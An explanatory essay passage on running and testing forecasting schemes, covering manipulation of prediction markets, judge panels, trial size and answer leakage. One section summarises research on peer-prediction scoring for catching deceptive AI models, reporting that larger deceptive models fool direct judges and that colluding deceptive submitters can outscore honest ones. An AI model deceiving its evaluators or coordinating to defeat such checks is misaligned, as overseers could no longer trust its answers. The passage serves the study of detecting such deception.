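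The method could sometimes tell valid arguments from invalid ones when the arguments were at most two levels deep. It could do so because arguments for false claims often contained a step that looked implausible even on its own.

The former regulator's argument divides easily into steps. One judge could decide whether the last few certificates took ten to fourteen months, and another whether that makes an opening within twelve months unlikely. Neither would be swayed by a well-told story about the rest. But an argument made entirely of true steps can still mislead if it leaves out the fact that lines can open on a provisional certificate. To catch such an omission, the panel would still need at least one judge who knows the subject and can see the whole argument.

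### Manipulating a market

Prediction markets have a built-in defence against manipulation, because anyone who pushes a price away from the truth gives other traders a chance to profit by pushing it back. The payment by improvement described earlier works the same way. A manipulator who believes the probability is 50% but moves the estimate to 80% loses 0.22 units on average, or $22 at the earlier rate, and someone who moves it back to 50% gains the same amount on average.

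A loss of $22 won't deter someone whose grant depends on the forecast, so the scheme relies on other people to correct the estimate. Traders did this in a laboratory market that the economists Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter studied in 2006. Some traders had a financial reason to distort the price, but it was no less accurate, because the others allowed for the bias in those traders' offers.

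Real markets proved less robust than laboratory ones. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made trades that moved prices in randomly chosen directions in 817 markets, then recorded the prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Laboratory traders could expect manipulation, while traders in a quiet online market may have thought a price change meant that somebody had new information.

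The foundation's claims resemble the quiet markets, because each claim may have only a few submitters and no outside source for what the judges will conclude. If everyone knows when submissions close, a manipulator can also move the estimate just before then, leaving others no time to correct it. Closing at a random time, as in the self-resolving market described earlier, makes this harder. The tram panel is less vulnerable because it can read the reasons for a large move and ignore any move without them.

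### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Between checks, an organiser might also look for dishonest submitters by comparing their answers with one another. The peer-prediction formulas described earlier gave students points for agreeing. A subtler version rewards answers that help predict what others will say. A correct answer can then score well even if others got the question wrong, because it may help predict their mistakes.

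Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to AI models. A small model estimates the probability of one submitter's answer, reads another submitter's answer, and estimates the probability again. The second submitter's score is the change in the logarithm:

score = log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

If the probability rises from 20% to 50%, the score is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers it from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69. The small model doesn't need to be given the correct answer. Qiu and his co-authors prove that nobody gains by lying if everyone starts from the same beliefs and the others are honest.

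In the main training test, training a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Training it afterward to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. Using a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly worked less well.

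When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, its direct ratings were worse than random guessing at distinguishing honest models from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still distinguished them when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger than the model that scored them. It worked better with a weak scoring model, probably because a strong one can work out the answers itself and gains less from reading a submission.

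Spotting deception is different from spotting errors. In a test of whether the scores could predict which answers were correct, the best correlation for peer prediction was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for direct ratings by the largest judge. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and negative for general knowledge. Forecasts about tram lines and verdicts on historical claims are probably more like humanities and general knowledge questions than mathematics.

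Peer prediction is also vulnerable to a hostile majority. With four submitters and a scoring model of 7 billion parameters, a single deceptive submitter scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. A much smaller scoring model still gave honest submitters higher scores when two were deceptive, and gave mixed results with three. The proof doesn't cover submitters who work together. An organiser could reasonably use the scores to decide whose answers to examine first, but if a large group scores well together, the organiser still needs a few verified answers to tell whether its members are well informed or just coordinating their answers.

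## Testing whether the judges improve on a simple average

Three judges may need days to read two hundred submissions, which is worthwhile only if their forecasts are more accurate than the simple average. To find out, an organiser has to forecast the same questions using both methods and compare the results with the actual outcomes.

### Five answers to every question

Suppose the tram panel's organiser has several hundred questions about events in the coming year, and submitters have sent estimates and arguments for all of them. The trial needs five answers to each question:

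- an estimate from judges working alone
- the plain average of the submissions
- the average of the submitters with the best past records
- an estimate from judges who see only the submitters' numbers
- an estimate from judges who see the numbers and the arguments

If judges who see all the submitted numbers and arguments forecast better than judges working alone, the submissions are useful. If those judges also beat the plain average, they improve on simple averaging. Comparing judges who see the arguments with judges who see only the numbers shows how much the arguments add. The trial also includes the average of the submitters with good records and an extremized average with its factor fixed beforehand, because either might do as well as any panel with almost no work.

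Judges can't forget what they have read, so the organiser needs three panels, one for each method. The panels should swap methods at random from question to question, because otherwise one method might win only because its panel had the best judges.

All three panels also need the same hours and the same search tools. Judges working alone can do more research in those hours because the others spend some of them reading. The search tool can matter more than the choice of judge. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave one AI model the results of four search services on 144 settled questions, and its Brier score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255, a spread of 0.043. When four different models read the same service's results, the spread was 0.027. *ForecastGym* also hid each question's betting-market price, which a model could otherwise have copied.

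### Scoring against outcomes

The organiser has to score all five answers against events whose outcomes the judges don't decide. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening, the panel says 20%, and the submitters' average is 35%. Scored against real outcomes, the panel's expected Brier score is 0.28 and the submitters' is 0.24, so the submitters do better. But if the organiser scores against the panel's verdict, the panel gets a perfect score by definition and the submitters are 15 points off.

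No event will settle most of the foundation's claims, so the foundation would have to run the trial on other claims. These need definite answers that nobody taking part can look up, such as the results of finished but unpublished studies. The foundation would still have to assume that its judges are about as good on claims about pre-industrial law as on the claims in the trial.

Asking readers to rate the judges' reasoning is a poor substitute for testing their forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied written explanations from the 2011–2015 US government forecasting tournament. Human ratings of an explanation correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the accompanying forecast. Average ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, although longer explanations didn't come with better forecasts.

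### How many questions the trial needs

Because every method answers the same questions, the organiser can subtract one method's Brier score from another's on each question and average the differences. This removes most of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which in this case comes to

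n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g²

where g is the gain the organiser wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.

The best AI supervisor described earlier improved on the mean by 0.0015 over 498 questions. If the per-question differences had a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error would be 0.05/√498, or about 0.0022, which is larger than the gain. A trial of that size would detect a real gain of 0.0015 only about one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 8,700 questions, whereas detecting a gain of 0.01 that often would take about 200.

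The 0.05 is an assumption, but it can be checked. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that the random variation in such a difference is at most about as large as the typical gap between the two forecasts, so a standard deviation of 0.05 fits two methods that typically differ by five percentage points. The p-values that Alur and colleagues report for other comparisons on the same 498 questions imply standard deviations of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. The supervisor's standard deviation may well have been below that range, since it left the mean unchanged on many questions. If it were 0.02, about 1,400 questions would be enough.

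| Standard deviation of the differences | To detect a gain of 0.0015 | Gain of 0.005 | Gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8,700 | 780 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 34,800 | 3,100 | 780 |
| 0.15 | 78,400 | 7,100 | 1,800 |

For a human panel, 200 questions is probably too few. If the panel moves ten points away from the average and lands on exactly the right probability, it gains 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But moves of ten points also raise the standard deviation to about 0.1, so the trial needs about 780 questions. Bigger corrections are easier to detect if they are right. A panel that moves 15 points to exactly the right probability gains 0.0225, and detecting that gain takes about 350 questions.

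These numbers also apply only if the questions are unrelated. Ten questions about the same tram line may all depend on the same safety certificate, in which case they provide little more evidence than one question. On one test of AI reading comprehension with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times as large. If an organiser's questions were that closely related, they would need nine times as many for the same precision.

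Three panels of three judges, with each judge spending an hour on a question, would need 1,800 hours for 200 questions and about 7,000 hours for 780. Most organisers could therefore test only for large gains, unless several pooled their results. AI judges are cheaper, and an organiser can run each one several times on a question and average the answers to remove some of the noise.

### When submitters influence the answer key

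When a verdict decides the scores, as with Van Nostrand's eight verdicts in 2019, a submitter's comment can influence the verdict used to score their forecast. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* calls this a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Scoring against outcomes removes this fault, because a comment can't affect an outcome such as whether a tram runs.

A foundation can measure the comments' effect on judges by giving each checked claim to two judges, only one of whom sees the comments. Suppose the submitters' predictions are on average 8 points from the verdicts of the judge who read the comments and 20 points from the other judge's. If the two judges are otherwise alike, the comments moved the verdicts about 12 points closer to the predictions. The comments may have been right, and claims with known answers would show whether they were. But the foundation should still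 pay submitters according to the verdicts of the judge who didn't read the comments.

### Answers that leak from the future

Waiting a year for outcomes is slow, so an organiser may prefer to use past events and limit the search engine to older pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these date filters on 393 settled questions. Google returned at least one page that gave the answer away for 41% of them, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55% of the 389 it could handle. One such page was a missile database from 2017 that its publisher had kept updating until 2023, and another was an old article with new headlines beside it. On 93 questions, an AI model scored 0.24 with leak-free pages, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 0.11 with pages that leaked strongly (lower is better).

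In a trial that reuses old estimates, leaked answers would favour the judges over the average, because the judges search today's web and the submitters made their estimates earlier.

The best protection is to save the evidence before anyone knows the outcome. Tao and colleagues recorded search results every two days while their questions were open. On 60 of the questions, a model reading the recorded results scored 0.224, where lower is better. When they repeated the same searches afterwards with date filters, the model scored 0.137 with one search service and 0.080 with another. Both of these later scores were better than the betting market's 0.176 on the full set of questions.

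An organiser who has no saved evidence can at least audit a sample. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a check of 10,000 search results that had already passed a filter, of which 137 (1.37%) still leaked. If leaks were spread evenly, a judge who read fifty results on a question would have an even chance of seeing at least one.

Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked. In a deliberately harsh test, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five warnings. The score worsened by 0.0007, which is small relative to the total score but nearly half of the supervisor's gain. The test also left out the supervisor, whose extra searches could have leaked. Another AI model in the study seemed to be the best until the researchers found that 17% of its searches leaked, affecting 57% of the questions.

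AI judges may also remember an outcome from their training, and even a partial memory distorts the score. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without any memory of it, but a faint memory that it happened raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty. Its Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that a perfect memory would give.

The usual check for remembered answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended, so none could have remembered an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because their general knowledge was fresher. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with a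 similar one that can't have seen the outcomes, or looking for a sudden jump in errors when the training data end. Using only events that happened after the model's release is simpler.

Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. A "no" on the tram question can't be confirmed until the full twelve months have passed, so if the question has settled after three months, the tram must have opened. A judge who knows that the organiser is using only settled questions can infer this. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier test had settled early in this way. They recommend using a question only when every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.

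### Choosing the winners afterwards

Suppose all two hundred submitters are equally good, and their estimates typically differ from the average by ten points. By MacKay's rule, luck alone can give their scores over 100 questions a standard deviation of about 0.01. The luckiest submitter would score about 0.027 better than a typical one. An organiser who picked the "best" submitters on the test questions, or showed the judges only those submitters' estimates, would mostly be selecting for luck.

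Differences in forecasting skill take many questions to show. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) calculates that over 100 questions, a forecaster with a typical error of 15 points has only about a 75% chance of beating one with a typical error of 20. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) finds, in simulations based on a forecasting contest, that even if the winner's probabilities had been exactly right, the winner would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of finishing first.

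The organiser should therefore choose submitters on earlier questions and test them on later ones. Karvetski and colleagues did this with successive tournament seasons and found that a forecaster's accuracy in one year was the best predictor they had of accuracy in the next. Metaculus similarly ranked its bots on separate questions. By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that combining evaluators' rankings of new ventures rarely beat the best single evaluator, but the researchers seem to have identified that evaluator from the same outcomes, so nobody could have known beforehand whom to follow.

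Methods need to be tested in the same way as people, because an organiser who tries five ways of briefing the judges and reports the most successful has also chosen it after seeing the results. Alur and colleagues compared three supervisors on the same 498 questions, which is another reason to expect the best one's small lead to shrink on new questions.

A submitter can also gamble on many related questions at once. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who treats one side's victory in an evenly matched election as certain when making every political forecast. This forecaster will look brilliant half the time. Testing over several separate periods makes such a gamble much less likely to succeed.

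### Easy questions and important ones

Easy questions can make any scheme look accurate. If a type of event happens 5% of the time, anyone who always forecasts 5% gets a Brier score of about 0.05. Easy questions can also hide the differences between methods. In the *ForecastGym* test, standard sports bets made up more than half of the data. The AI models came within 0.004 of the market on those bets, so a trial that used only them would have made the models look nearly as good as the market. Almost all of the models' shortfall came from other subjects, such as album sales and awards.

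The organiser can prevent this by drawing the questions at random from those the panel would face in practice, fixing the list before anyone submits, and reporting each type separately. Tao and colleagues also left out questions with a market price below 10% or above 90%. That makes a trial more sensitive, but it removes unlikely events, some of which matter most.

The extreme case is the investor described earlier, who would fund only one company in a hundred. If her crowd gives every company a 1% chance, it is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.0099, but she learns nothing about which company to fund. The 2019 experimenters worried that the questions easiest to give to outsiders may generally be the least important, partly because some important questions are too confused or open-ended to put into numbers. A trial scored on outcomes may make this worse, since it can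 include only questions whose outcomes will be known soon.

To check for this, the organiser can have someone rate each question's importance before the submissions arrive, then see whether the judges still improve on the simple average for the important ones. Weighting the scores by importance also helps, but it takes more questions. If ten questions in a hundred each count nine times as much as the others, the hundred provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. The organiser should also list the questions that nobody could phrase as a forecast, because the trial can't test whether the scheme would help with those.

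The investor could also record which companies she would fund after seeing only the average, and which she would fund after reading the arguments. But she would want to fund only about five of five hundred companies, too few for a reliable comparison. She would probably learn more by reading the arguments of the few submitters who said "yes".
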